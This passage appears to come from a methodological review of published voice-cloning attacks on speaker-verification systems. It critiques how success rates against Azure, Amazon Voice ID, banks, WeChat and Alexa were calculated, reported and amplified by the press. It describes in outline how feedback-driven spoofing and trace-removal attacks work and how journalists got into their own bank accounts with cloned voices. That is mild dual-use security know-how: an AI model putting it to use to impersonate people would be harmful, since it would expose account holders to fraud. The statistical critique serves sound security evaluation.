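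Chen and colleagues also tried FakeBob without feedback from the target service. They built the clips on open models and sent only the finished versions to TalentedSoft, where 5.0% succeeded, even with the same enrolment recordings. The two tests took place at different times and perhaps at different thresholds, but the drop from 100% to 5% is mostly due to the lack of feedback. A bank that tells callers only whether they got through, and blocks them after a few failures, is much closer to the test without feedback.

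### The 98% result on Azure

Kamel and Sood (2025), in *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)*, reported a 98% success rate against verification on Azure. Their attack starts with a synthetic copy of the target's voice, made with Fish Speech, and changes quiet parts of the recording. It submits each altered version to the service and uses the response to choose the next alteration. It makes up to 100 tries in each of three modes and stops at the first acceptance.

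A clip counted as one success may therefore have been submitted up to 300 times. If each submission had an independent 1.3% chance of passing, 98% of clips would succeed within 300 tries, but only about 6% would do so within five. The published rate is consistent with this case, but also with one in which nearly every clip passed on the first try. Kamel and Sood report an average of 21.6 queries per success, but for attacks on spoofing countermeasures, not on Azure.

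The fourth version of the paper leaves out other details that a reader would need:

- **Sample size.** The general design has 40 LibriSpeech speakers with five attack clips each. If all 200 clips went to Azure, 98% means 196 successes. The paper does not give a count for Azure, and 49 out of 50 would produce the same percentage.
- **Threshold.** The paper states none. The attack stops when the service returns a positive decision, so the team probably relied on Azure's own verdict at the default of 0.5.
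- **Date.** The paper gives no test date. The test must have taken place before Azure's service closed in September 2025, and nobody can repeat it.

The two Azure studies also differ on what the service returned. Chen and colleagues describe only scores, while Kamel and Sood describe a score and a decision. Microsoft's documentation matches Kamel and Sood's description, at least for verification, though Chen and colleagues' earlier study may have used an older version of the interface.

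Kamel and Sood also do not explain how they enrolled LibriSpeech speakers. Microsoft requires an activation phrase for enrolment, and LibriSpeech's audiobook readings would hardly ever contain it. Chen and colleagues enrolled LibriSpeech speakers too, so the requirement evidently did not stop everyone, but it is unclear which version or mode of the service each team tested.

Some of the paper's summary figures do not match its tables. The discussion gives a success rate of at least 82.7% against systems that combine a verifier with a countermeasure, but the tables include combinations at 66.5% and 30%. The 82.7% figure may be left over from an earlier version, so anyone who cites the paper should say which version they used.

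### What a recall of 0.76 and an equal error rate of 0.6 mean

Alongside the 98%, Kamel and Sood report a recall of 0.76 and an equal error rate of 0.6 for Azure. Random guessing would give an equal error rate of 0.5, so 0.6 makes sense for a commercial product only if the attack clips were used as the "other people" in the calculation. The figure doesn't measure how well Azure told ordinary speakers apart.

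Recall is the share of genuine clips that the service accepted, so Azure rejected about 24% of them. The paper also lists an F1 score, which combines recall and precision, of 0.56. That fits a test with equal numbers of genuine and attack clips in which Azure accepted 76% of the genuine clips and 98% of the attack clips.

The equal error rate probably adds nothing new. To calculate one properly, a tester moves the threshold until the two error rates meet. But for all seven combinations of task and system in that table, the reported value is within about 0.01 of the plain average of the two error rates at the threshold in use. For Azure the average is:

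(0.98 + 0.24) / 2 = 0.61

The team seems to have calculated the figure from accept and reject decisions alone. If so, it is not evidence that 60% of attack clips would be accepted at a stricter threshold.

The reported recall implies that Azure accepted attack clips more often than genuine ones. This may be because an attack clip could have up to 300 tries, while a genuine clip had only one, as far as the paper describes. Still, the false rejection rate of 24% is far above the 0.72% that Chen and colleagues measured. Their rate may be lower because their speakers read fixed phrases, which makes the task easier. Some LibriSpeech clips may also have been too short for Azure to process, and the team may have counted them as rejections. Choosing between these explanations would require the threshold and the service's raw responses.

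### The baselines such a test needs

Both teams tested verification on Azure, so their results can be put next to each other.

| Azure verification | Chen and colleagues | Kamel and Sood |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine samples rejected | 0.72% | About 24% |
| Zero-effort impostors accepted | 0.72% | Not reported |
| Unmodified clones accepted | 10% | Not reported |
| Attack clips accepted | 61.86% | 98%, with up to 300 tries per clip |

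The most serious gap is the missing figure for unaltered clones. Kamel and Sood designed their alterations mainly to get past spoofing countermeasures, and Microsoft did not offer its verifier as a countermeasure. Unaltered Fish Speech clones might have passed Azure's verifier just as often, in which case the 98% would be due to voice cloning alone.

Chen and colleagues did test unmodified clones, which passed 10% of the time on Azure and 40% on Jingdong. Their own attack had similar success on both services, so it improved on cloning by 52 percentage points on Azure but only 26 on Jingdong. They made the clones with an open toolkit based on research from 2018, and the clones often lost the natural rhythm of the target's speech. Current tools are much better, so a new study has to measure its own clones instead of reusing the 10% figure.

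Including genuine samples and zero-effort impostors adds little work, because a tester needs them anyway to set a threshold. They help interpret the attack's success rate, which may be high because the service also accepts one stranger in seven, or low because it rejects most of its real customers. The tester has to apply the same threshold to these samples as to the attack and allow the same number of tries, preferably in the same session. With a false acceptance rate of 0.72% and 300 independent tries, a stranger would have an 89% chance of being accepted at least once. Real tries by one person are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but comparing 300 tries for the attacker with one for the stranger still makes the attack look more effective than it is.

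If the service returns scores, a tester can save every score and publish all four rates across the whole range of thresholds. The most useful results are those at fixed false acceptance rates, such as 1% (one stranger accepted in 100) and 0.1%, which, unlike raw thresholds, mean the same thing on every service. A bank that knows its own false acceptance rate could then look up the attack rate that applies to it. If the service returns only decisions, the tester can repeat the test at several settings if the account allows it, and otherwise can measure the rates only at the vendor's threshold.

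Saved scores can mislead when the attack adapts to the service's responses. Chen and colleagues finished their clips before sending them to the service, so it is fair to count how many would pass at a higher threshold. Kamel and Sood's attack stopped as soon as the service accepted a clip, perhaps often with a score just above the threshold. Counting those clips at a higher threshold would make the attack look weaker than it is, since a real attacker would have kept going. The tester has to rerun this kind of attack at each threshold.

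## Success rates calculated from separate tests

Some published success rates are calculated from separate tests of a system's components, not measured by attacking the whole system. Kassis and Hengartner separately tested Amazon Connect Voice ID, a set of academic spoofing countermeasures and two speech-to-text services. From the results they calculated how often an attacker would get past a combination of all three within six attempts. The calculated rate was 15.55% for one combination that included Voice ID and 99% for one that did not. Both figures have since circulated as test results, usually without the calculation.

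### What the researchers tested

The attack alters synthetic copies of the victim's voice to remove traces that countermeasures check for. It assumes the attacker has about 15 minutes of the victim's speech, but it needs no feedback from the target system.

The researchers took their synthetic speech from ASVspoof 2019, a public dataset for research on spoofing. They listened to a few thousand recordings and kept 474 that they judged good enough to fool a person. These clips imitate 48 speakers and come from 13 speech-synthesis and voice-conversion algorithms. The results therefore apply to the better output of 2019 technology.

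For Voice ID, Kassis and Hengartner enrolled each speaker with 30 seconds of genuine speech, joined from several recordings. To set their own threshold, they compared half of another 480 genuine recordings with the right speaker's template and half with someone else's. They chose the threshold at which the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates were both 6.45%. They do not report that threshold, so readers cannot tell how far it was from Amazon's default of 90.

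At this threshold, Voice ID accepted 69.15% of the unmodified clips and 65.3% of the modified ones. These are the paper's only direct measurements of Amazon's product, which had no countermeasure at the time (Amazon added one later). The modifications, which the team designed mainly to get past countermeasures, did not raise the acceptance rate.

To find out how much a countermeasure would help, the researchers ran the clips through 14 open countermeasures. They had also asked vendors, including Aculab and ID R&D, about commercial ones but received no reply. The open models accepted between 1.89% and 4.01% of the unmodified clips. They accepted more of the altered clips, from 11.6% for the most robust model, WAV2VEC, to 65.82% for the weakest, MCG.

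These models probably don't match the very best commercial products, although Kassis and Hengartner consider them comparable to leading ones. ID R&D won the ASVspoof 2019 challenge with an equal error rate of 0.22%, while the best open model with a result on the same dataset had 0.83%.

The two sets of tests also seem to have used different audio. The clips apparently reached Voice ID through phone calls, which cut the sampling rate from 16 kHz to 8 kHz, but the countermeasures in the combined results received clean files. The team also tested eight countermeasures on phone audio, with new thresholds for most of them. Acceptance of modified clips fell from 65.82% to 32.46% for MCG but rose from 15.82% to 23.03% for the RawDarts model. The success rates in the combined results might therefore be higher or lower on a real call, and the paper contains no combined rates for phone audio.

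### From 15 clips to 15.55%

The 15.55% is for Voice ID combined with RawDarts. The calculation has three steps:

1. Count the modified clips that passed both Voice ID and RawDarts, and divide by the number tested. The paper omits this share, but the published results imply 3.23%.
2. Multiply by 0.86, the average success rate against speech-to-text. This gives the chance p that a single attempt passes all three checks.
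3. Assume that attempts are independent, and calculate the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds.

In numbers:

p = 0.0323 × 0.86 = 0.0278

three attempts: 1 − (1 − p)³ = 8.1%

six attempts: 1 − (1 − p)⁶ = 15.55%

Working backwards from either published figure gives the same p of about 2.8%:

1 − (1 − 0.081)^(1/3) ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.1555)^(1/6) ≈ 0.028

The rates for three and six attempts are therefore the same measurement reported twice.

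The 3.23% share matches only 15 clips out of 464. With five fewer accepted clips, the six-attempt rate would have been 10.6%, and with five more, 20.3%. The rates for Voice ID with the other 13 countermeasures also correspond to whole numbers of clips out of 464, although the team started with 474. Voice ID may have returned no verdict for the other ten.

The table shows the same reconstruction for five of the 14 countermeasures. The clip counts and single-attempt rates follow from the published six-attempt rates.

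| Countermeasure combined with Voice ID | Modified clips accepted by the countermeasure alone | Clips accepted by both | One attempt, including speech-to-text | Six attempts, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 17.93% | 9 of 464 | 1.7% | 9.55% |
| RawDarts | 15.82% | 15 of 464 | 2.8% | 15.55% |
| AASIST-L | 21.94% | 53 of 464 | 9.8% | 46.22% |
| MCG | 65.82% | 185 of 464 | 34.3% | 91.95% |
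| SSNet | 61.81% | 218 of 464 | 40.4% | 95.52% |

Kassis and Hengartner call the RawDarts combination the strongest, but three others in their results have lower rates, including LCNN at 9.55%.

The factor of 0.86 comes from only 25 clips. Microsoft's speech-to-text service passed 24 of them and Google's passed 19, and 0.86 is the average of the two pass rates. A bank would normally use one service. The six-attempt rate for RawDarts would be 13.9% with Google's service and 17.2% with Microsoft's.

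The speech-to-text test was also easier to pass than a real prompt. The team compared the transcript of each modified clip with that of its unmodified version, and allowed for the service's usual share of wrong words. It assumed that the unmodified clip would contain the right words. It applied the 0.86 factor only to modified clips, so the published rates for unmodified clips don't include it.

### Why the separate rates cannot simply be multiplied

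In the first step, Kassis and Hengartner counted the clips that passed both the verifier and the countermeasure. They could have taken a shortcut and multiplied the two acceptance rates, as a reader with only the separate results would have to do. For Voice ID and RawDarts that gives:

0.653 × 0.1582 = 10.3%

Calculating from the separate test results gives about 48 clips that should pass both tests, but only 15 did. Using this calculation would have raised the six-attempt success rate from 15.55% to 43%. For LCNN, the calculation gives 54 clips, but only nine passed. It can also give too low a number. For SSNet, it gives 187 clips, but 218 passed.

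Multiplying the two success rates gives the rate of passing both checks only if a clip's chance of passing one doesn't depend on whether it passes the other. Here, most clips that fooled RawDarts did not fool Voice ID. Some synthesis algorithms may produce natural-sounding speech that is a poor likeness of the victim, while others may produce a good likeness that sounds unnatural. A breakdown by algorithm would show whether this is the reason, but the paper doesn't include one.

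The researchers used the shortcut for speech-to-text because 25 clips were too few to count joint successes. They justified it by saying that the attack almost always succeeded against speech-to-text, but its success rate on Google's service was only 76%.

### Whether six attempts are independent

Nobody in the study made six attempts on one account. Kassis and Hengartner acknowledge that their alterations involve almost no randomness, so repeating the attack on the same clip would give nearly the same result. They still assume that attempts are independent, because an attacker can choose among many synthesis algorithms and train them on different recordings of the victim.

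This makes the attempts different, but the victim and her template stay the same. If some voices are easier to imitate than others, a failed first attempt is evidence that the second will fail too. The strength of this effect depends on how the risk is spread across victims. The table shows four invented populations in which a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time on average.

| How vulnerable the victims are | One attempt | Six attempts |
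|---|---|---|
| Every victim has a 10% chance per attempt | 10% | 47% |
| Half have a 20% chance, the rest none | 10% | 37% |
| One in five has a 50% chance, the rest none | 10% | 20% |
| One in ten is always vulnerable, the rest never | 10% | 10% |

A test with one attempt per victim could not distinguish these populations. The formula describes only the first, and any variation between victims lowers the six-attempt rate. Such variation may be common, as Chen and colleagues' results on TalentedSoft and iFlytek suggest: some speakers seemed much harder to imitate than others.

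The 474 clips covered 48 speakers, an average of about ten each, so the researchers could have made a better estimate by counting how many speakers had at least one success in six clips. The result depends on how the 15 accepted clips were spread across speakers. Suppose every speaker had ten clips and the attacker picked six at random. If the 15 clips imitated 15 different speakers, about 16% of speakers would be vulnerable within six attempts, after allowing for speech-to-text. If they imitated only two speakers, about 4% would be. The published 15.55% is close to the top of this range.

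The calculation could also understate the risk, because it averages over 13 algorithms and a competent attacker would use the best one. If most of the 15 clips came from a single algorithm, an attacker who used only that algorithm would succeed in well over 2.8% of attempts.

### How a stranger would do by the same calculation

The threshold is another reason to be careful with the 15.55%. It let in 6.45% of strangers who spoke normally, and RawDarts accepts about 98% of human speech. A stranger who read the prompt correctly in her own voice would therefore pass about 6.3% of the time, more than twice the attack's 2.8%. If attempts were independent, as assumed for the attack, she would get in within six attempts about a third of the time. Her true chance would be lower because her voice hardly changes between attempts.

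Calculated this way, strangers would succeed more often than the attack with seven of the 14 countermeasures combined with Voice ID. The low combined rates are therefore weak evidence of what the attack adds at a threshold this lenient. The attack could still be harmful, because a bank could use a stricter threshold, which would probably reject more strangers than good clones.

### Which system the 99% refers to

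The abstract gives a success rate of up to 99% with six attempts. Two combinations reach 99%, both with MCG as the countermeasure. The rate is 99.01% with the verifier that the paper calls ASVTarget1 and 99.33% with ASVTarget3. The researchers built both verifiers with Kaldi, an open speech toolkit. Neither the verifiers nor the countermeasure is a commercial product.

The 99% success rate is also calculated. The published figures imply that 296 of the 474 clips passed both MCG and ASVTarget1. Multiplying that share by 0.86 gives a single-attempt rate of 53.7%, which the formula converts to 99%. If even 5% of victims were immune to the attack, the rate could not exceed 95%.

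ASVTarget1 was an unusually easy target for this attack. It accepted 94.3% of modified clips but only 66.24% of unmodified ones, and Kassis and Hengartner think this is because one of the alterations relied on a verifier of the same type. Voice ID, whose design is unknown, showed no such increase. The highest six-attempt success rate with Voice ID was 95.52%, when it was combined with SSNet.

### The press release's figures for Amazon

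The University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*, a press release about the paper, gives different figures for Amazon. It describes "a recent test" against Amazon Connect that had a 10% success rate in one four-second attack, rising to over 40% in less than thirty seconds. It attributes the 99% to "less sophisticated" systems and mentions no countermeasure in connection with Amazon.

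The paper reports no such test. Its result for Amazon's verifier alone is 65.3%, far above 10%. An earlier preprint, *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2021), is not the source either. It describes a different attack, evaluated on open verifiers, with success rates of up to 93.57%. Kassis discussed the work in IT Brew's *University of Waterloo team breaks voice-authentication systems*, but the article does not contain the two figures. No published experiment that produced them has been found.

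The release's figures of "10 per cent" and "over 40 per cent" were most likely calculated too. They fit the combination of Voice ID and AASIST-L, which has an implied single-attempt rate of 9.8% and a published six-attempt rate of 46.22%. At the paper's figure of about four seconds per attempt, six attempts would take about 24 seconds. If this is right, the release's figures are for Amazon's verifier combined with an academic countermeasure that Amazon is not known to have used.

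The timing also suggests this. By default, Voice ID needed ten seconds of speech to check a caller, so six separate checks on a live call would take at least a minute. The "less than thirty seconds" is probably the time needed to prepare the clips.

The 10% and 40% could still come from a later, unpublished test. University of Waterloo's *Waterloo researchers uncover flaw in voice authentication systems* (2023) dates the announcement to 28 June 2023, nine months after Amazon added spoofing detection. A "recent" test might therefore have included that detector, which the paper had left for future work. *Assumption Stress-Testing for Machine Learning Security* (Kassis, 2026), a doctoral thesis, also investigates voice authentication and may contain more data. Until a source is found, the two figures should not be cited as measurements of Amazon's service.

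The release also states that the method "can fool most voice authentication systems within six attempts". In the paper, the calculated six-attempt success rate is above 50% for 47 of the 70 combinations of verifier and countermeasure, so "most" is a fair summary of the table. The rate is above 50% for only six of the 14 combinations with Voice ID, the one commercial verifier.

### How the figures changed as others repeated them

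Press coverage made the claims stronger. Help Net Security's headline, *Cybercriminals can break voice authentication with 99% success rate*, dropped "up to", although the article applied the 99% figure only to less sophisticated systems. *Attackers Can Break Voice Authentication With up to 99 Percent Success*, a summary on the security-research site SoS-VO, raised the rate to 99.9% in its first sentence.

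Biometric Update's *PhD student uses deepfake to pass popular voice authentication and spoof detection* changed the meaning of the Amazon figures. It reported that four-second attacks succeeded 10% of the time and "attacks closer to 30 seconds" succeeded 40% of the time. A reader would conclude that longer recordings work better, but the release describes a success rate that rises as time passes.

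The article also states that Amazon added anti-spoofing software in response and that this worked until Kassis removed the digital markers from his deepfakes. The release had said that developers in general introduced countermeasures. According to the paper, the researchers tested Voice ID without a countermeasure and reported their findings, and Amazon then deployed one. Biometric Update thus credited the researchers with defeating a countermeasure they had not yet attacked.

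Pindrop, which sells a competing product, read the paper's results more carefully and gave the correct minimum in its range for the combined systems, 9.55% to 99%, but did not mention that these were calculated rates for six attempts. It also reported that its own detector was 98.3% accurate on fully modified clips. If that means the detector missed 1.7% of them, the six-attempt formula would give the attacker a 9.8% success rate. Comparing Pindrop's 98.3% with the paper's 15.55% would therefore mix a detection rate for single clips with an attack rate for six attempts.

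Academic citations omit the same details. Kamel, Sood and colleagues write that the success rate of the earlier attack "fell to just 15.55%" against Voice ID and RawDarts. They mention neither the six attempts nor the calculation. They use the figure as evidence that the attack struggles against modern defences, but the single-attempt rate of 2.8% would have supported their point better. Elsewhere in the paper, they criticise the earlier study for relying on a "cumulative metric", so they evidently knew that its combined results were not single-attempt rates.

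The citation also encourages a misleading comparison with their own 98% success rate on Azure, in a test that allowed up to 300 submissions per clip and involved no separate countermeasure. If the earlier attack had 300 independent attempts, each with a 2.8% chance of success, the formula would give it a success rate of over 99.9%.

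## Demonstrations on live accounts and the number of trials a rate needs

None of the tests described so far broke into a real customer's account. Journalists have done this, nearly always with their own accounts. Their tests cover the whole login as the bank set it up, including its threshold. But they make only a handful of calls to one account, and measuring a success rate takes far more trials than any live account allows.

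### The twin who got in on the eighth try

The demonstration with the clearest count of attempts used a human mimic, not synthetic speech. In 2017 Dan Simmons, a reporter for the BBC programme Click, opened an HSBC account and enrolled his voice. His twin brother Joe then phoned the bank and imitated him. According to the Guardian's *HSBC voice recognition system breached by customer's twin* (2017), Joe failed seven times and got in on the eighth try. He could see balances and recent transactions, and the system offered him transfers between accounts, but he could not withdraw money. Computer Weekly's *HSBC voice authentication tricked by twins* reported that callers also had to give a name and date of birth.

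Computer Weekly calls the twins identical, while the Guardian and Finextra (*Twins fool HSBC voice biometrics*) call them non-identical. If they are identical, the result is less worrying for other customers, since few people have a relative who sounds so similar.

HSBC defended the system as more secure than PINs and passwords but cut the number of permitted tries to three, which would have stopped Joe. Bank officials added that a fraudster with a recording would fail because the system could detect synthetic voices, a claim the twins' experiment did not test.

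One success in eight tries suggests a rate of 12.5%, but even if the tries were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.3% to 41%. They probably weren't independent, because Joe could adjust his imitation after each failure.

### Cloned voices on phone lines

Later reporters used cloned voices. In February 2023, Joseph Cox of Vice got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a clone made from about five minutes of his speech. A Guardian Australia journalist then did the same at Centrelink, the Australian welfare service, with four minutes of audio. In the BBC article *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, Vahl described getting past the voice checks at Santander and Halifax with a clone made from a radio interview.

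In 2025 Amanda Hoover of Business Insider used a voice clone to talk to a human agent at her American bank, as AlterNet's *'A tactic scammers are increasingly adopting'* describes. Hoover was unsure whether the bank had noticed the clone. Her call tested the agent and the bank's procedures more than any voice software.

| Institution | Account tested | Tries | What else the caller used | Result |
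|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | Reporter's, called by his twin | 8 | Name and date of birth | Balances, transactions, offer of transfers between accounts |
| Lloyds | Reporter's own | Several failures, then a success | Date of birth | Balances and transactions |
| Centrelink | Reporter's own | Not reported | Customer reference number | Self-service account |
| Santander and Halifax | Reporter's own | Only successes reported | Registered phone number | Past the voice check |
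| Hoover's bank | Reporter's own | Not reported | Card number, last four Social Security digits | Balance, but no change of PIN or email address |

IAPP's *AI voice and video tool creates convincing replicas*, a news item from an association of privacy professionals, reports that the Wall Street Journal columnist Joanna Stern also fooled her bank's phone login in 2023. It gives even less detail, omitting both the name of the bank and the number of tries.

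The British banks responded similarly. Lloyds told Vice that voice login was optional and safer than security questions, that it was deploying countermeasures, and that it knew of no fraud against its customers with a synthetic voice. Santander told Vahl that it had not seen any fraud resulting from voice login. These statements are weak evidence of safety, because a bank learns of a theft when the customer complains, and a caller who only listens to the balance may leave nothing for the customer to notice.

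The Australian agencies kept their systems. Slashdot's *AI Fools Voice Recognition Used To Verify Identity By Australian Tax Office* quotes the Guardian as reporting that Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, would not say whether it would change anything. On its undated page *Create your voiceprint*, Services Australia invites callers to enrol by repeating "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times. A privacy notice from the Australian Taxation Office (2026) shows that the tax office was still enrolling voiceprints in January. Slashdot's headline names the tax office, but the journalist got into a Centrelink account. The tax office's system might have had a different threshold or asked for different details.

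### What one success proves

A successful attack on a live account proves that the login's security failed at least once with whatever checks the institution had switched on, which an interface test cannot show. For example, a cloned voice got through Services Australia's login even though the agency claimed that its system included liveness detection, which should distinguish a live speaker from a recording.

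The Guardian's success does not establish how often a cloned voice would get through. Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication* notes that the newspaper did not reveal the number of tries. Nuance, which supplied the voice biometrics, referred the Guardian to a blog post claiming 86 to 99% accuracy in detecting synthetic voices. If this means that the detector misses between 1% and 14% of clones, at least one clone in ten independent tries would get past it 10% of the time at the lower miss rate and 78% of the time at the higher. One success after an unknown number of tries is therefore compatible with either end of Nuance's range.

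The cause is also unknown. A bank's threshold may have been too low, its spoofing countermeasure may have been off, or the clone may have been good enough to beat a well-configured system. Cox got in only after changing his clone, which suggests its quality mattered. But he could not see the scores, so he could not tell whether the last version passed easily or by luck.

Testing one's own account removes some obstacles that an attacker would face. Vahl called from her registered number, and she acknowledged that a criminal would first have to steal her phone and keep it unlocked. Biometric Update says that location data might expose many fraudsters but not an account's owner. The reporters also knew their own dates of birth and customer numbers. Their tests are therefore better evidence about the voice check than about the risk to a customer whose attacker has only a recording.

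Nobody can rank vendors from these cases either. Halifax's reply to Vahl repeats much of what Lloyds had told Vice, almost word for word. The two banks belong to the same group and may well use the same engine, so their failures could be two observations of one product. A bank may be missing from the list because its system is better or because no journalist has an account there.

### The tests that nobody publishes

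A journalist's failed attempt to break into their own bank account is less newsworthy than a successful one, so the published cases are probably a biased sample. Suppose 20 journalists each test one bank, and each has a 5% chance of getting in. There is a 64% chance that at least one will succeed, and readers will then hear about the success but not the 19 or so failures.

Among the cloned-voice cases, Vice mentions failed attempts but not how many, and Vahl describes only successes. Vahl did repeat her test at home with an ordinary iPad speaker, so her first success is less likely to have been luck. Hoover's partial failure is useful because such results seldom appear, although she still had a balance to report. Reporters could avoid much of this selective reporting by setting the number of calls in advance and publishing every outcome.

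The published successes have encouraged much broader claims. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained at a Federal Reserve event in July 2025 that some banks still accepted a voiceprint as authorisation to move large sums. He said AI had "fully defeated" that method. He gave no rate, and none of the reporters in the table moved money to a third party. His practical advice would still be sound if the rate were far below 100%, because a bank has good reason not to authorise a large transfer by voice alone if even a few per cent of clones pass.

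### Phone apps and smart speakers

In *Hello, It's Me*, Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021) tested live accounts with a known number of people and tries. They recruited 14 volunteers and cloned each person's voice from 20 recorded sentences. The volunteers first confirmed that their real voices worked, then played the cloned clips to their own phones.

The messaging app WeChat let users log in by reading out a fixed eight-digit number and allowed six voice attempts a day. Each volunteer went through six cloned clips of the number twice. Nine of the 14 volunteers (64%) got in at least once, but on average only 1.33 of a volunteer's six clips (about 22%) worked. All six clips worked for one volunteer, and only one or two worked for most of the other eight who got in.

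With only 14 people, the 95% interval around the 64% runs from about 39% to 84%. The attacker would also need the victim's number, which the volunteers had shared with the researchers.

For Amazon's assistant Alexa, the team counted a success when Alexa responded to a cloned command as it did to the real one. This happened in 62.2% of 98 trials, but the rate varied greatly by command:

| Request to Alexa | Volunteers whose clone succeeded |
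|---|---|
| Name the person talking | 5 of 14 |
| Read the calendar, no day given | 7 of 14 |
| Make a doctor's appointment | 8 of 14 |
| Check email | 9 of 14 |
| Add a calendar event | 10 of 14 |
| Donate to a charity | 10 of 14 |
| Read this week's calendar | 12 of 14 |

The request to name the speaker is the most direct test of recognition, and it had the lowest success rate. Alexa may have answered some of the other requests without a close voice match. In limited tests, the wrong person's real voice sometimes gave access to data that voice profiles should have protected. Wenger and colleagues do not say how often, so readers cannot subtract the successes that any stranger's voice would have had.

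The team also gives an overall success rate of 63% for WeChat and Alexa. This appears to be the average of 64.3% for WeChat, which is the share of people with at least one success, and 62.2% for Alexa, which is the share of commands that succeeded. The two products would look much less alike if the WeChat figure were the success rate per clip.

Chen and colleagues, who tested Azure with files sent over the internet, also played their clips aloud to three voice assistants. They report success rates of 60% on Google Assistant, 46% on Apple's Siri and 70% on Alibaba's TMall Genie. These rates show that the attack can work through a loudspeaker and a microphone, but they are less reliable for comparing the assistants. If each rate came from 50 independent trials, two equally vulnerable assistants would differ by at least 14 points, the gap between Google Assistant and Siri, about one time in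 six.

### How many trials a low error rate needs

Small rates need the largest tests. Take NIST's limit of one false acceptance in 10,000. Suppose a tester submits n independent samples from strangers and the service rejects them all. If the true false acceptance rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below p once that chance has fallen to 5%:

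(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For p = 0.0001 (0.01%), n is about 30,000. At Jingdong's limits, the earlier example of access costs, that many queries would take 60 days and cost 15,000 RMB.

The same rule applies to small tests. If all ten clips fail, the exact formula still allows a success rate of up to 26%.

A single false acceptance makes the test longer, as the table shows for the same 0.01% limit.

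| False acceptances | Trials needed | Days at 500 queries a day | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 60 | 15,000 RMB |
| 1 | 47,400 | 95 | 23,700 RMB |
| 2 | 63,000 | 126 | 31,500 RMB |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans 30,000 trials, sees one acceptance and then extends the test to 47,400 gives the service a second chance to pass, so the confidence level falls below 95%.

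A good service can easily fail the shortest test. If its true false-acceptance rate is 0.005%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a false acceptance. The tester would need more trials to give such a service a fair chance of passing.

These calculations show only that a rate is below a limit. To estimate the rate itself, testers often use a rule from the speech researcher George Doddington: collect at least 30 errors. The number of errors in repeated tests varies by roughly its square root, which for 30 is about 5.5. A 90% interval extends 1.645 times that far in each direction:

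1.645 × √30 / 30 ≈ 0.30

With 30 errors, the tester can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within about 30% of the measured one. If the error rate is 0.01%, finding 30 errors takes about 300,000 trials. Under Jingdong's limits, these trials would cost 150,000 RMB and take 600 days.

Live accounts cannot supply 30,000 trials. With HSBC's limit of three attempts, that many would use up the attempts on 10,000 accounts. A laboratory can reuse people, and 174 volunteers, each compared with all the others, give 30,102 comparisons. But each volunteer takes part in 346 of them, so one person whose voice resembles many others could cause many of the errors. For the trials to be strictly independent, each would need a new pair of people, or 60,000 people in all.

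### Why 100 clips of one person are not 100 trials

Attack success rates are usually much higher than 0.01%, so measuring them takes fewer trials. However, researchers often make many clips of a few people, and clips of the same person tend to succeed or fail together.

The within-speaker correlation, ρ, measures how strongly results for the same person go together. At 0, knowing that one clip passed reveals nothing about that person's next clip. At 1, either all of a person's clips pass or none do. With m clips per speaker, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative is:

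effective sample = total clips / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Consider a hypothetical test of 10 speakers with 100 clips each, in which 90% of the clips pass and ρ is 0.2:

effective sample = 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 1,000 / 20.8 ≈ 48

For 1,000 independent clips, the 95% margin would be:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 1.9 percentage points

Replacing 1,000 with 48 widens it to about 8.5 points. Even that is slightly too narrow, because the factor of 1.96 assumes many speakers. The factor for ten speakers is 2.26, which gives 9.8 points.

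The next table keeps the factor of 1.96 and the same correlation, and varies the design.

| Speakers | Clips per speaker | Total clips | Effective sample | Margin around 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 36 | 9.8 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 48 | 8.5 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 8.3 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.9 points |

With ten speakers, the effective sample cannot exceed 10 / 0.2, or 50, however many clips the researchers make. Going from 100 to 10,000 clips would use about 20 more days of Jingdong's allowance and narrow the margin by only 1.5 points, far less than recruiting 90 more speakers would.

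A correlation of 0.2 is lower than published results for Azure imply. Besides WeChat and Alexa, Wenger and colleagues tested Azure, with ten cloned phrases for each of 20 speakers from each of two public datasets. Azure accepted 29.5% of the phrases for speakers from VCTK, a collection of short English readings, and 21.5% for speakers from LibriSpeech. If every speaker had been equally easy to imitate, about 94% would have had at least one phrase accepted, but only 62.5% did. The published spread between speakers implies a correlation of about 0.44 for VCTK and 0.25 for LibriSpeech.

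A simple way to allow for this is to treat each speaker as one observation. The VCTK speakers' individual success rates had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. Dividing by the square root of 20 and multiplying by 2.09, the factor for 20 speakers, gives a margin of 15 points, so the success rate is 29.5% with an interval from about 15% to 44%. Treating the 200 phrases as independent would have given a margin of only 6.3 points.

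This margin accounts only for chance in which speakers the researchers drew from the dataset, not for differences between those speakers and a bank's customers. On Azure, clones of the women in VCTK succeeded 47.3% of the time and clones of the men 7.8%. In a third dataset, clones of native English speakers succeeded twice as often as those of non-native speakers (15.0% against 7.5%), though both rates varied widely between individuals. A test with mostly male speakers could have made the same service look several times safer, even with thousands of clips.

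## Experiments on open models used as evidence about commercial services

Researchers can test an open model without the limits of a live account or a paid interface. They can download ECAPA-TDNN, submit as many clips as their hardware can process, choose any threshold and repeat the test on the same model a year later. Now that Microsoft and Amazon have closed their services, testing an open model is often the only option for an outsider. Two papers from 2026 use such experiments to draw conclusions about commercial services. Their results are good evidence that synthetic speech can defeat speaker verification, but they cannot establish how often it would defeat a particular service.

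### What has to match

On a surrogate model, a clip x passes if its score against the surrogate's template v′ reaches the threshold the researcher chose:

s′(x, v′) ≥ θ′

On a commercial service, the same clip may have to meet two conditions:

s(g(x), v) ≥ θ AND countermeasure accepts g(x)

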